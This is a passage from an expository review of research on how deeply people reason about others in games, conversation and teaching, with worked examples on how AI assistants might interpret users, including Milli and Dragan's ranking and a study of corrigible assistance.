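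Georganas and colleagues got a more mixed result when they told students whether their opponent had the highest or the lowest test score in the room. Students reasoned at higher levels against the top scorer in the undercutting games, but not in the guessing games. The effect of a stronger opponent may therefore depend on whether the game gets people to think about their opponent at all.

### Forty rounds with the same opponent

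All of these players had to guess how others would reason without ever seeing what those others did. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) reports nine substudies in which players could learn from their opponents' moves. In these, 553 people played versions of rock-paper-scissors, usually in six matches of 30 to 40 rounds each. The versions differed in the number of moves available (three or four), the payoffs, whether the screen showed recent moves, and whether the opponent was a person or a program.

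The safest strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to be unpredictable, but people are bad at being random, so an opponent can exploit their patterns. Buergi and colleagues compared several assumptions about how level-0 players choose and found that one based on past moves fitted best. A level-0 player tends to repeat the move she has played most often recently. A level-1 player chooses the move that beats her opponent's recent favourite. A level-2 player expects her opponent to reason like a level-1 player, and chooses the move that beats the one she expects.

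Suppose your opponent has mostly been playing rock. Her likely next move depends on her level and on what you have been playing:

| Your recent favourite | Level-0 opponent | Level-1 opponent | Level-2 opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Paper | Rock | Scissors | Scissors |
| Scissors | Rock | Rock | Scissors |

In rock-paper-scissors, if you and your opponent have both favoured rock, her next move points to a single level of reasoning. But if you have favoured paper and she has favoured rock, scissors could come from level 1 or level 2, and you need more rounds to tell which.

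In the model that Buergi and colleagues fitted, a player does this sorting by Bayes' rule. She starts with a belief about her opponent's level and, after each move, gives more weight to the levels that predicted it well. She then responds to the resulting mixture. Suppose she considers levels 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, and that opponents make the move their level predicts 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two moves 20 per cent of the time. If both players have favoured rock and the opponent plays paper, the probability of level 1 rises from 33 to 60 per cent. Two more rounds that point just as clearly to level 1 raise it to 82 and then 93 per cent. In a one-shot game, she would have to choose her move with the probability still at 33 per cent.

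To test whether people adapt in this way, Buergi and colleagues had 86 participants play against programs that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. The participants believed they were playing against people. When 54 players rated how human their opponents seemed, the ratings for people and programs did not differ.

More than 95 per cent of the 86 participants adapted to their opponents to some degree, and about 80 per cent adapted successfully to all three levels of opponent. For 79 per cent of participants, the model estimated a highest level of 3, the level needed to beat a level-2 opponent. Participants scored above chance against every program, but their scores fell as the programs reasoned more deeply. They differed widely in how much evidence they needed before changing strategy.

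Fifty of these participants played in a brain scanner. Buergi and colleagues used their brain activity to estimate how much each player was revising her belief about the opponent's level. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.82 with the model's figures. The same method gave a correlation of 0.67 in a new group of 47 people. This supports the idea that people keep revising their view of how the other person reasons, but the evidence is indirect because the revisions come from the model rather than from players' reports.

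Feedback makes deeper reasoning easier. A player can learn from her opponent's past moves how far the opponent reasons and what the opponent's level-0 behaviour would be, so she doesn't have to imagine it. If she assumed a shallow opponent, she has reason to reconsider after losing several rounds. In Alaoui and Penta's terms, feedback can raise the level she plays without changing her bound.

However, the difference from one-shot games arises partly because researchers measure different things. A one-shot game shows the level a player uses on one occasion, whereas Buergi and colleagues report the highest level a player can reach. Someone whose highest level is 3 should still play at level 1 against a level-0 opponent. Their result also comes from a single game, in which each further step of reasoning only means moving to the next option in a circle.

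### When the opponent is a machine

Buergi's participants thought they were playing against people, and earlier work suggests this matters. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play against the same kinds of program but described the game in two ways. In one, participants looked for an opponent hiding behind a wall or a tree. They played in groups in the same room, and the instructions said they would face four different players. In the other, they chose between two slot machines. The choices and feedback were otherwise the same.

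One program chose at random but picked one option 65 per cent of the time. The other three learned from the participant's choices. The simplest tracked how often the participant chose each option and responded to that, which makes it a level-1 player. The other two were at levels 2 and 3.

Over 60 rounds, the 26 participants in the analysis won an average of 1.79 more rounds than they lost at hide-and-seek, but lost 1.28 more than they won with the slot machines. The gap of about three rounds is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Everyone played hide-and-seek first, so they may have been more tired by the slot machines. But they did equally well against the random program under both descriptions, which counts against tiredness or boredom as the explanation.

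In hide-and-seek, participants beat the programs at levels 1 and 2 and drew with the one at level 3, much as Buergi and colleagues' results would suggest. At the slot machines, they tended to repeat their own last choice or pick the option that had just won. These habits are good enough against a biased machine, but a program that predicts them can exploit them. Devaine's participants had the same feedback in both settings, yet did worse when they had no reason to think of an opponent with a mind. This is some evidence that Buergi's participants could not have succeeded by trial and error alone.

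A user who thinks of an assistant as a device may reuse whatever prompt worked last time without considering what the assistant will infer from it. But people do not always expect a machine to be mindless. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three, first with two other students and later with ChatGPT and Claude.

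The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the language models. Three students chose 0 against other students, and 11 chose it against the models. Of those 11, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that all three players would choose 0 and share the prize. That is an odd expectation in a contest, since sharing a fixed prize gains the players nothing as a group.

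Some of the drop may reflect practice, because everyone played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against students was the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks from about 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent, though with fewer people the rise is just short of significant (p = 0.066).

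The students who chose 0 overestimated these models, which had both chosen 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes gave them the game two months earlier. The students' mistake didn't hurt their chances, because any number below 50 wins against two guesses of 50. A student therefore couldn't have learned from winning the prize alone whether she had judged the models correctly. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, so people may expect something quite different from today's assistants.

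Together with the earlier experiments, these results suggest that people respond more to how they believe a machine behaves than to the fact that it is a machine. Agranov's students reasoned less deeply against computers they knew were choosing at random. Many of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students guessed as if the language models reasoned more deeply than other students did.

### What dealings with other people reveal

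Suppose an assistant has access to a user's emails to her landlord. She answers his likely objections in advance and leaves out anything he might use against her, so she is clearly thinking about how he will read what she writes. Then she types "lease end date" to the assistant, as she would into a search box. She probably just wants the date. An assistant that assumed she was reasoning as deeply as in her emails might wonder why she wants it and whether she is hiding a plan to move out.

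The emails are weak evidence because almost everything that affects how deeply she reasons has changed. A mistake with the landlord could lose her the flat, while a badly worded request wastes a few seconds. She also has a view of how her landlord thinks, but may have none of how the assistant does. The assistant can't correct for this by assuming that everyone reasons less deeply about machines. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, half of the students guessed lower against the language models than against people, but 38 per cent guessed higher.

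In the study by Georganas and colleagues, depth of reasoning carried over poorly between two kinds of game. If it carries over just as poorly from people to assistants, a user's record with other people is no better a guide to how deeply she will reason about an assistant than the spread of levels in the population. Her behaviour towards the assistant itself should count for more, especially in similar tasks. Her depth may also change with use. Someone who has read hundreds of the assistant's replies has had the kind of feedback that helped Buergi's participants adapt, and may now choose her words with its habits in mind. That experience can become outdated when the company replaces the model.

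## How deeply people reason when they teach, talk and cooperate

Most of the games discussed so far are contests, but a user and an assistant usually want the same thing, so experiments on teaching, conversation and coordination are closer to their situation. People still take only a few steps of reasoning in these experiments, and those who send a message tend to think about the other person more reliably than those who receive it.

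### Showing someone how

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. In the main experiment, 58 people moved across a grid of tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe or lose the player two points, and the players knew which colours were safe. Half of them played only for points. The other half also knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that the watcher's points would count towards their own bonus.

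The players who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and stepped back and forth between safe tiles. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Both groups won about the same number of points, so the detours did not lower scores.

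Ho and colleagues explain these detours with a model of what the observer will conclude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player can reach the goal equally quickly over an orange tile or a white one. A player who is just doing the task crosses orange half the time if it is safe, and 2 per cent of the time, by mistake, if it is dangerous. An observer who starts out undecided becomes 96 per cent sure that orange is safe after seeing her cross it, because 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02) = 0.96. If she takes the white route instead, the observer's belief that orange is safe falls from 50 to 34 per cent.

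In the model, a player showing the task chooses each route with a probability proportional to b^α, where b is how strongly the observer would believe the truth after seeing that route. A larger α makes her pick the most informative route more consistently. If orange is safe, she crosses it 74 per cent of the time when α is 1 and 89 per cent when α is 2. On the ladder of literal and teaching types, the player who just does the task is at level 0, the observer at level 1 and the player who shows it at level 2.

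People teach in this way even when it seems unnecessary. In another experiment, 59 people walked to one of three marked goals, and arriving was enough to reveal the goal. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing the goal took the more informative route in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were not. Those showing the goal also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted. An assistant that relied on this model would miss some of the ways people teach.

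These experiments made teaching easy. Before the main task, the players had spent eight rounds working out for themselves which colours were safe, so they knew what a learner needs to see. They were told about the learner and paid for the learner's success. A user who lets an assistant watch her fill in an expense form may never have had to learn the task by watching, and every detour to teach the assistant takes up her time. The results show that people can teach at level 2 when they have a reason to, but not how often they do so unprompted.

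*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment in which players lost a point for every step. Some tiles could carry the player over dangerous ones but did not always work. The model that best predicted people's demonstrations had them planning around what an observer would think they were trying to do. Someone who plans this way may risk a jump that fails, because even a failed attempt shows what the tile is for.

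Ho and colleagues also showed the 464 routes from the coloured-tile game to new people, and told some of them that the player had been trying to communicate. The odds of judging a colour correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the player really had been showing the task, and about 1.14 times as high when observers had been told to expect communication. The teacher's effort helped more than the learner's awareness of it. A standard learning algorithm also learned more from the teaching routes. The experiment found no clear evidence that expecting communication helped more when the player was communicating, although in theory it should help only then.

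### Three objects and one word

Conversation has a different starting point, because words already have meanings before anyone reasons about the speaker. The best-known model of reasoning about the speaker is the Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. A speaker wants a listener to pick one of them, may use only one word, and says "blue".

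| | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after hearing "blue" | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Speaker's chance of saying "blue" for this object | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after hearing "blue" | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The literal listener, at level 0, knows only what the words mean and guesses between the two blue objects after hearing "blue". The speaker, at level 1, chooses each word with a probability proportional to the literal listener's chance of picking the right object after hearing it. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so she uses each half the time.

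The pragmatic listener, at level 2, reasons backwards from these choices. The speaker is more likely to say "blue" if she means the square, so he is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.33) = 60 per cent sure that she does. He can be surer if she favours the better word more strongly. For example, if she weighs each word by the fourth power of the literal listener's chances, she says "blue" for the circle only one time in 17, and his belief in the square rises to 89 per cent.

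This calculation assumes that the speaker is equally likely to talk about any of the objects. If the blue circle is so eye-catching that people talk about it twice as often as either of the others, the pragmatic listener's belief that the speaker means the blue square falls to 43 per cent, so he favours the circle even though he still reasons about the speaker.

The speaker in this model is at level 1, while the teaching human, who does much the same job, is at level 2. The speaker's level is lower because the listener already knows what her words mean and does not have to work it out from how people behave.

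### Whether listeners reason about speakers

Frank and Goodman tested their model online with people who each saw a single set of objects. Its predictions correlated at 0.99 with listeners' choices, which seemed to show that ordinary listeners reason at level 2. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that most of the test items could not show this. In about a third, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40 per cent, reasoning could not settle which object the speaker meant. Only about 17 per cent were puzzles like the one with the blue square.

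Sikos and colleagues therefore compared the model with a simpler one, in which listeners know what words mean and which objects stand out but don't think about the speaker. With about 1,100 listeners and 24 kinds of item, the simpler model did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87. The gap widened when they excluded cases where the models predicted 0 or 100 per cent, with correlations of 0.61 for the simpler model and 0.52 for the other.

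In the puzzles themselves, the share of listeners who chose the object that a pragmatic listener should prefer depended on the word they saw:

| Experiment | Colour word ("blue") | Shape word ("boot") |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 46% |
| Second | 64% | 45% |
| Third, with a bomb to disarm | 61% | 37% |

If no object stands out, the basic recursive model predicts 60 per cent in every cell. Listeners came close to this only in the second and third experiments, and only for colour words. Sikos and colleagues suggest that a colour word on its own is unexpected, since people usually name objects with nouns, and that the surprise may prompt listeners to think about the speaker. The third experiment also raised the stakes by having participants imagine that a villain had planted a bomb in their city. They found the task more engaging but showed no more sign of reasoning about the speaker.

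The speakers did much better. When one word was more informative than the other, they chose it 97 per cent of the time if it was a shape word and 89 per cent if it was a colour word. Speakers may have done better partly because they only have to think about how a literal listener will take a word, while listeners also have to think about the speaker doing this. This suggests that a user may choose her words carefully and still read an assistant's reply literally.

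### Speakers and listeners one by one

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, had each person play 66 rounds, which let them estimate each individual's level of reasoning. They used pictures of monsters and robots and limited which words speakers could use. This made some puzzles easier than others.

If the word "square" is not available, a speaker who picks any true word at random always says "blue" when she means the blue square, but only half the time when she means the circle. A level-1 listener, who expects such a speaker, hears "blue" and gives the square a probability of two thirds. If "square" is available, a random speaker says "blue" equally often for both objects, so the level-1 listener has to guess. Only a level-2 listener, who expects the speaker to choose the more informative word, can then solve the puzzle.

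Listeners chose the right object in 77 per cent of the easy puzzles and 57 per cent of the hard ones. These averages, together with those for speakers, closely matched a model in which every speaker is at level 1 and every listener is at level 2. The estimates for individuals looked quite different:

| Level | Speakers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 30% |
| 1 | 84% | 56% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |

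The model that matched the average listener therefore fit only one listener in seven. An assistant that modeled its users on averages like these could credit most of them with a step of reasoning they do not take.

Speakers in the table average 0.9 steps and listeners 0.8, compared with about 1.5 in Camerer and colleagues' contests. The comparison is rough, because level 0 here includes knowing what words mean and because Franke and Degen did not look for levels above 2. Still, people do not appear to reason more deeply when they share an aim. A shared aim does make a single step more useful, because a speaker who takes one step already picks informative words.

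Within this game, people were fairly consistent. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, each person either chose more or less at random in a given type of puzzle or picked the right object at least 75 per cent of the time. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) repeated the listening task with 254 people, using plain coloured shapes. People who did better on tests of logical reasoning and theory of mind drew more of the inferences. Mayn and Demberg found no evidence that working memory mattered, although Camerer and colleagues had cited its limits as a reason to expect few people to reason at high levels.

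Mayn and Demberg also doubt that people at level 1 actually reason about a random speaker. In an earlier study, they told listeners that the messages came from a simple computer program and explained how it chose its words. A level-1 listener should still have favoured the object with fewer available words, but these listeners took the messages literally and guessed. As in the contests, a person's level describes what she chooses better than how she reasons.

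### Making allowances for the speaker

A listener who can reason about speakers has to decide how much thought a particular speaker put into her words. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025) tested whether people do this. Listeners saw a red square, a red triangle and a third object, and received the message "red". They knew that no message for "square" existed. They divided 100 points among the objects by how likely each seemed to be the one the speaker meant.

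Listeners who believed the message came from an adult gave the square 71 points on average, while those who believed it came from a four-year-old gave it 57. But in the second version of the story, the child was writing to an alien, which might have affected the answers.

Mayn and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 160 people, dropping the alien and adding photographs of a real child. Participants again gave the square 71 points when the message came from the adult, and they gave it 62 when it came from the child. When the researchers only mentioned a child, without the alien or photographs, they found no clear effect. Listeners seem to need a vivid reminder of who is speaking before they make allowances.

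Mayn and colleagues model these allowances with a weight λ, the listener's confidence that the speaker picks the best word. With probability 1 − λ, the speaker picks a true word at random. Both kinds of speaker say "red" for the square, since no other word fits. Only the random speaker says "red" for the triangle, and she does so half the time. The square should therefore get a share of 1/(1 + (1 − λ)/2), which is 100 points when λ is 1, 80 when λ is 0.5, and 67 when λ is 0.

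So even a listener who thinks the child chooses at random should give the square 67 points. The average was lower because many people split their points evenly between the two red objects. This also happened with adult speakers, and 33 of 80 listeners with an adult speaker in the second experiment said they had guessed.

Some listeners who did think about the speaker got the arithmetic wrong. One estimated a 25 per cent chance that the child had gone by colour alone, and people who reasoned like this tended to give the triangle the same number of points. The model gives it only 11, because a child who chose at random would often have said "triangle". An assistant could use the same kind of weight for how carefully a user chose her words, and calculate correctly. The listeners' explanations also suggest that a low weight can have different causes. Listeners worried that an adult might have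 rushed, but that a child might not be able to work out the best word.

### What people leave unsaid

In the reference game, the listener learns from the word the speaker did not use. Everyday conversation is similar. Someone who answers a question about siblings with "I have a brother" probably has no sister, because mentioning her would have been easy and relevant.

Silence can mean much more when the speaker has something to hide. Suppose a restaurant gets a hygiene score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. It can display the true score or nothing. A diner who reads nothing into a missing score expects the average, 3. A restaurant that anticipates this displays any score of 3 or more and hides a 1 or a 2. A diner who anticipates that expects a missing score to be 1.5 on average. The restaurant then does better to display a 2 as well, so a missing score can only mean 1.

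The diner who reaches this conclusion is at level 4, counting from the diner who reads nothing into silence. Few people reason that far in other experiments, so we would expect real diners to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in an experiment on disclosure and found that people who received no information were not suspicious enough.

Assistants shouldn't correct for this by becoming suspicious of every omission. Suppose a user asks for help with a reference for a former employee, and her notes don't mention punctuality. If the finished reference has the same gap, an employer may have reason to wonder, because a writer who wants the employee to look good would leave out lateness. But the user has no such reason to hide anything from the assistant, so she probably just didn't think of punctuality. An assistant that assumed the employee was often late might write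 a lukewarm reference for someone who was never late.

An assistant can also go wrong by assuming that when a user doesn't mention a problem, there isn't one. Suppose a user asks it to book a table for six without mentioning allergies, and one in five such groups includes someone with an allergy. If 80 per cent of users with an allergy in their group would mention it, her silence lowers the probability of an allergy from 20 to about 5 per cent. If only 30 per cent would mention it, the probability is still about 15 per cent. How much the assistant can learn from her silence depends on how likely she was to think of allergies at all.

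### Choosing the same thing without talking

Sometimes people have to match each other's choices without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. A choice that people settle on because it stands out is called a focal point.

The simplest version of the problem is the Hi-Lo game. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 points each if both choose High, 1 point each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, report that virtually everyone chooses High. Standard game theory cannot explain why. High is the best response only if the other player chooses High, and the other player faces the same problem, so reasoning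 about what each expects the other to expect never settles the choice.

The level-k model ends the chain by assuming a level-0 player who chooses at random. Against her, High earns 1 point on average and Low earns half a point, so a level-1 player chooses High, and so does every higher-level player. Team reasoning avoids the chain because a player asks "What should we do?", sees that both choosing High is best for the pair, and does her part.

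Both theories predict High in this game, but they disagree about the Stag Hunt. In the version Gold and Colman discuss, two hunters who go after a stag together get 9 points each, and a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes after hares gets 8 points if the other tries for the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. With a partner who chooses at random, hunting the stag earns 4.5 points on average and hunting hares earns 7.5. A level-1 player therefore hunts hares, as does everyone at a higher level, while two team reasoners hunt the stag.

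The theories can also differ on what makes a choice stand out. Suppose two colleagues win a prize if they separately choose the same item from a list of three popular films and a railway timetable. If level-0 players choose their favourite, a level-1 player picks the film she thinks is most popular, but her colleague may pick a different one. Team reasoners can both see that the timetable is the only item that isn't a film, and choose it. But if level-0 players choose the most noticeable item, the level-k model also predicts the timetable. As in hide-and-seek, the model's prediction depends on what the researcher assumes about level 0.

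The evidence does not clearly favour either team reasoning or the level-k account. Gold and Colman cite experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in support of team reasoning, but also as evidence that level 1 is the most common, followed by level 2. They add that level-0 behaviour may not be consistent from game to game, which is a problem for the level-k account. People may well use both kinds of reasoning.

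Team reasoning has its own weakness, which is that it works only if the other person does it too. A lone stag hunter gets nothing. Bacharach's version of the theory allows for this by including the probability that a player reasons as part of a team. Suppose team reasoners care about the two hunters' total points and everyone else hunts hares. Going for the stag is then worthwhile for the pair only if more than 75 per cent of people are team reasoners. In Sugden's stricter version, people reason as a team only when they have some assurance that the others will.

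Caring about the user does not solve the assistant's coordination problem. In Hi-Lo, the players' payoffs are already the same, so a player who cared only about the other would face the same choice. Suppose a user writes, "Move the meeting to 5/6." She and the assistant both want to mean the same day, and reading the date as either 5 June or 6 May would work if they both did it. Thinking harder about what she expects the assistant to expect won't settle which reading to use. If their shared calendar puts the day first, the assistant can sensibly choose 5 June, because that convention is the most likely to work for both of them. But the user may have typed the date out of habit, so her earlier messages are worth checking too. If they suggest 6 May, the assistant should ask which date she meant.

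## What it costs an assistant to be wrong by one level

An assistant often can't tell whether someone is just doing a task or trying to teach it something. People do both, so an assistant that always assumes one will sometimes be wrong. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake does more harm. They proved that an assistant that expects teaching from a person who is just doing the task never does better than one that takes a teaching person's actions literally, and suggested that reading people literally may be safer. Their proof covers a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't show which reading is better on average, because that depends on how many people teach and on what the assistant does with its conclusions.

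### Grass or pavement

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal. The robot knows the pavement is allowed, but thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or off limits. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route half the time, because both are equally good for her. A teaching human always takes the grass, to show the robot that it's allowed.

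An assistant that sees someone on the grass can conclude that grass is fine, whichever kind of human it assumes. If the person is on the pavement, a literal assistant allows for people who could have used the grass but happened not to, so it gives "grass is fine" a probability of (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3. A teaching-aware assistant expects anyone who could use the grass to do so, so it gives a probability of 0.

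We can score the assistants by squaring the difference between this probability and the truth (1 if the grass is fine, 0 if not) and averaging over all cases. With a literal human, the literal assistant is off by 2/3 in the quarter of cases where the grass is fine but she takes the pavement, and by 1/3 in the half of cases where the grass is off limits. Its average squared error is therefore 1/4 × 4/9 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/6. The errors for the other pairs are as follows.

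| Average squared error | Teaching human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching-aware assistant | 0 | 1/4 |
| Literal assistant | 1/18 | 1/6 |

A literal assistant misses part of the lesson when a human is teaching it, so it ends up too unsure, while a teaching-aware assistant sometimes becomes certain of something false when the human is literal. For example, if a user books a train when a flight would have suited her just as well, a literal assistant learns a little about her preferences, but a teaching-aware assistant may conclude that she refuses to fly.

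### Why the ranking always holds

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human H and an assistant R share. H₀ is the literal human, H₁ the teaching human, R₀ the literal assistant and R₁ the teaching-aware one. Milli and Dragan proved that in any common-payoff game,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof needs one line for each inequality:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with her.
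- H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, because that is how Milli and Dragan define a teaching human.
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with her.

The errors in the grass example are, in order, 0, 1/18, 1/6 and 1/4. The payoff can be the accuracy of the assistant's conclusions, as here, or the value of its later actions. The proof also works at higher levels, for any human and assistant and the pair one round of reasoning above them.

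The proof depends on three assumptions, and each can fail. The human and the assistant must share a payoff, which excludes users who want to hide something from the assistant. The assistant must respond perfectly to the kind of human it assumes, which requires an exact model of how such a person behaves. And the human must do no worse by taking the assistant into account.

The last assumption can fail even though it allows for clumsy teaching, because a person can do worse by expecting too much of her listener. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated speakers who named the colour or shape of a picture, or both, so that a listener could pick it out from five. The listener had learned the words imperfectly. One speaker chose her words for a listener who would take them literally. Another expected the listener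 to reason about her choice of words, so she used fewer of them. When the listener did reason this way, it picked the right picture 85.6 per cent of the time with the first speaker and 81.2 per cent with the second. The second speaker's extra step of reasoning saved some words but lowered accuracy.

### How many people have to be teaching

Milli and Dragan's main comparison is between a literal assistant with a teaching human and a teaching-aware assistant with a literal human. These pairs involve different people, but an assistant can choose only how to interpret people, not whom it serves. The more useful measure is therefore regret, which is how much worse the assistant does with a given person than it would have done if it had interpreted her correctly. In the grass example, the literal assistant's regret with a teaching human is 1/18, and the teaching-aware assistant's regret with a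 literal human is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12.

The ranking guarantees that the literal assistant's worst case is at least as good as the other assistant's, because both do worst with literal humans and the literal assistant serves them at least as well. That is a reason to choose it if the designer wants to limit the damage, but a designer who cares about the average also needs to know what share of people teach.

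If that share is s, the literal assistant's average error in the grass example is (3 − 2s)/18 and the teaching-aware assistant's is (1 − s)/4. The two are equal at s = 0.6, so the teaching-aware assistant does better once more than 60 per cent of people teach. If grass is fine in 90 per cent of places and the assistant knows it, this threshold rises to about 85 per cent, because most literal humans on the pavement could have used the grass.

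An assistant can also average over both kinds of people. If 60 per cent teach, only 20 per cent of people who could use the grass take the pavement. An assistant that knows this gives "grass is fine" a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 1/6 after seeing someone on the pavement. Its average error is 1/12, compared with 1/10 for either of the other assistants.

An assistant doesn't need to know exactly what share of people teach. One that assumes half do has an average error of 0.18 with literal humans and 0.02 with teaching humans. In either case, that is at most 0.02 worse than reading the human correctly. Either of the other assistants risks a much larger regret.

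### The case for more depth

Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer aims from behaviour, looks for the aims that would make someone's behaviour a good choice if she were acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches her make coffee could adopt her aim as its own and try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes she makes coffee efficiently, which is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would also show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

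Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the common-payoff game described earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human and robot always have a best pair of strategies in which the robot needs only the current state of the world and its current probability for each possible aim, however long they have worked together. That pair is still hard to compute, and it is the best they could do if they had agreed on their strategies beforehand, which a user and an assistant rarely do.

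Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested whether teaching helps a robot that doesn't expect it. In one simulated grid, an expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A simulated teacher visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of aims, the robot inferred the aims more accurately and acted on them more effectively after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. This supports the middle inequality in the ranking, since even a literal assistant gains when the human teaches.

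Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated a robot that expects a person to teach it through her actions. She wants to make soup, but the robot believes she wants salad, and she can't or won't correct it in words. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that reads her literally doesn't work out what she wants. The robot that expects teaching reasons from the same action that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps with the soup.

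With four possible recipes, the simulated pairs made the right one this often:

| How the human chooses | Literal human and literal robot | Teaching human and teaching-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisily | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisily | 38% | 70% |
| With little noise | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

Deeper reasoning can help a great deal, although it helps little when the human's choices are very noisy. But each robot in the table works with exactly the kind of human it models, so the table shows what a pair gains when both reason more deeply, not what happens when only the robot does.

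Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, also found that teaching helps when both sides are machines. In their example, a green block lies near a red one, and the teacher wants to show that the blue block belongs next to the green one. Moving the blue block there would also put it near the red one, so the goal would be unclear. A better teacher moves the green block to the blue one. Artificial learners learned faster when the teacher chose clearer demonstrations and the learners trained themselves to recognise aims, especially when there were few demonstrations. However, the teacher and learner used the same method of inference, and a person and an assistant may not.

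Even two deep reasoners can misunderstand each other. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. If she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, then pressing blue is the right way to ask for red. Either convention works if she and the robot both follow it, as with the date "5/6".

The problems studied are also very small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier studies of such games used about ten or fewer possible settings for the human's aims. The paper's own environment has around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

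### Whether a user can correct the assistant

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) responded to the worry that teaching-aware assistants are fragile. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, they argue that such assistants are easier for users to steer, whether or not the assumption about teaching is accurate.

In their example, a human and a robot are building with blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places the next block and the robot places the last. She has to put hers at the side if she wants the wide shape, but either position is equally good for the tall one.

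A block at the side fits both aims, as a walk on the pavement does. If a literal robot starts with a probability b that she wants the wide shape, it raises that to 2b/(1 + b) after she puts a block at the side. When b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot puts its own block on top. If she puts hers on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. They finish with the tall shape either way, so she cannot get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit on what a literal robot can learn an "inference ceiling".

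A teaching-aware robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape and a block on top to mean the tall one, so its user can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that going from the literal robot to the teaching-aware one is enough to reach the best possible result if every aim has its own signal and sending that signal leaves the user no worse off. Both conditions hold for the blocks, because a block on top is as good as one at the side for the tall shape. They tested the method only in simulation.

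Being able to steer the robot helps her only if she knows that she is steering. A literal human who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the teaching-aware robot then builds the wide one. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape, and the robot knows this. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| Right shape built | Teaching human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
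| Teaching-aware robot | 100% | 62.5% |
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |

The results still follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the literal robot now has the larger regret. It loses 25 points with a teaching human, while the teaching-aware robot loses 12.5 with a literal human. The teaching-aware robot does better on average once a third of people teach, compared with 60 per cent in the grass example.

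If only a tenth of people want the wide shape, this threshold rises to 78 per cent. The literal robot then gets the shape right 90 per cent of the time, but only because it always builds the tall one. People who want the wide shape never get it, however clearly they try to signal. An assistant's average accuracy can hide this kind of failure, which affects only people with unusual aims.

### A test on people's demonstrations

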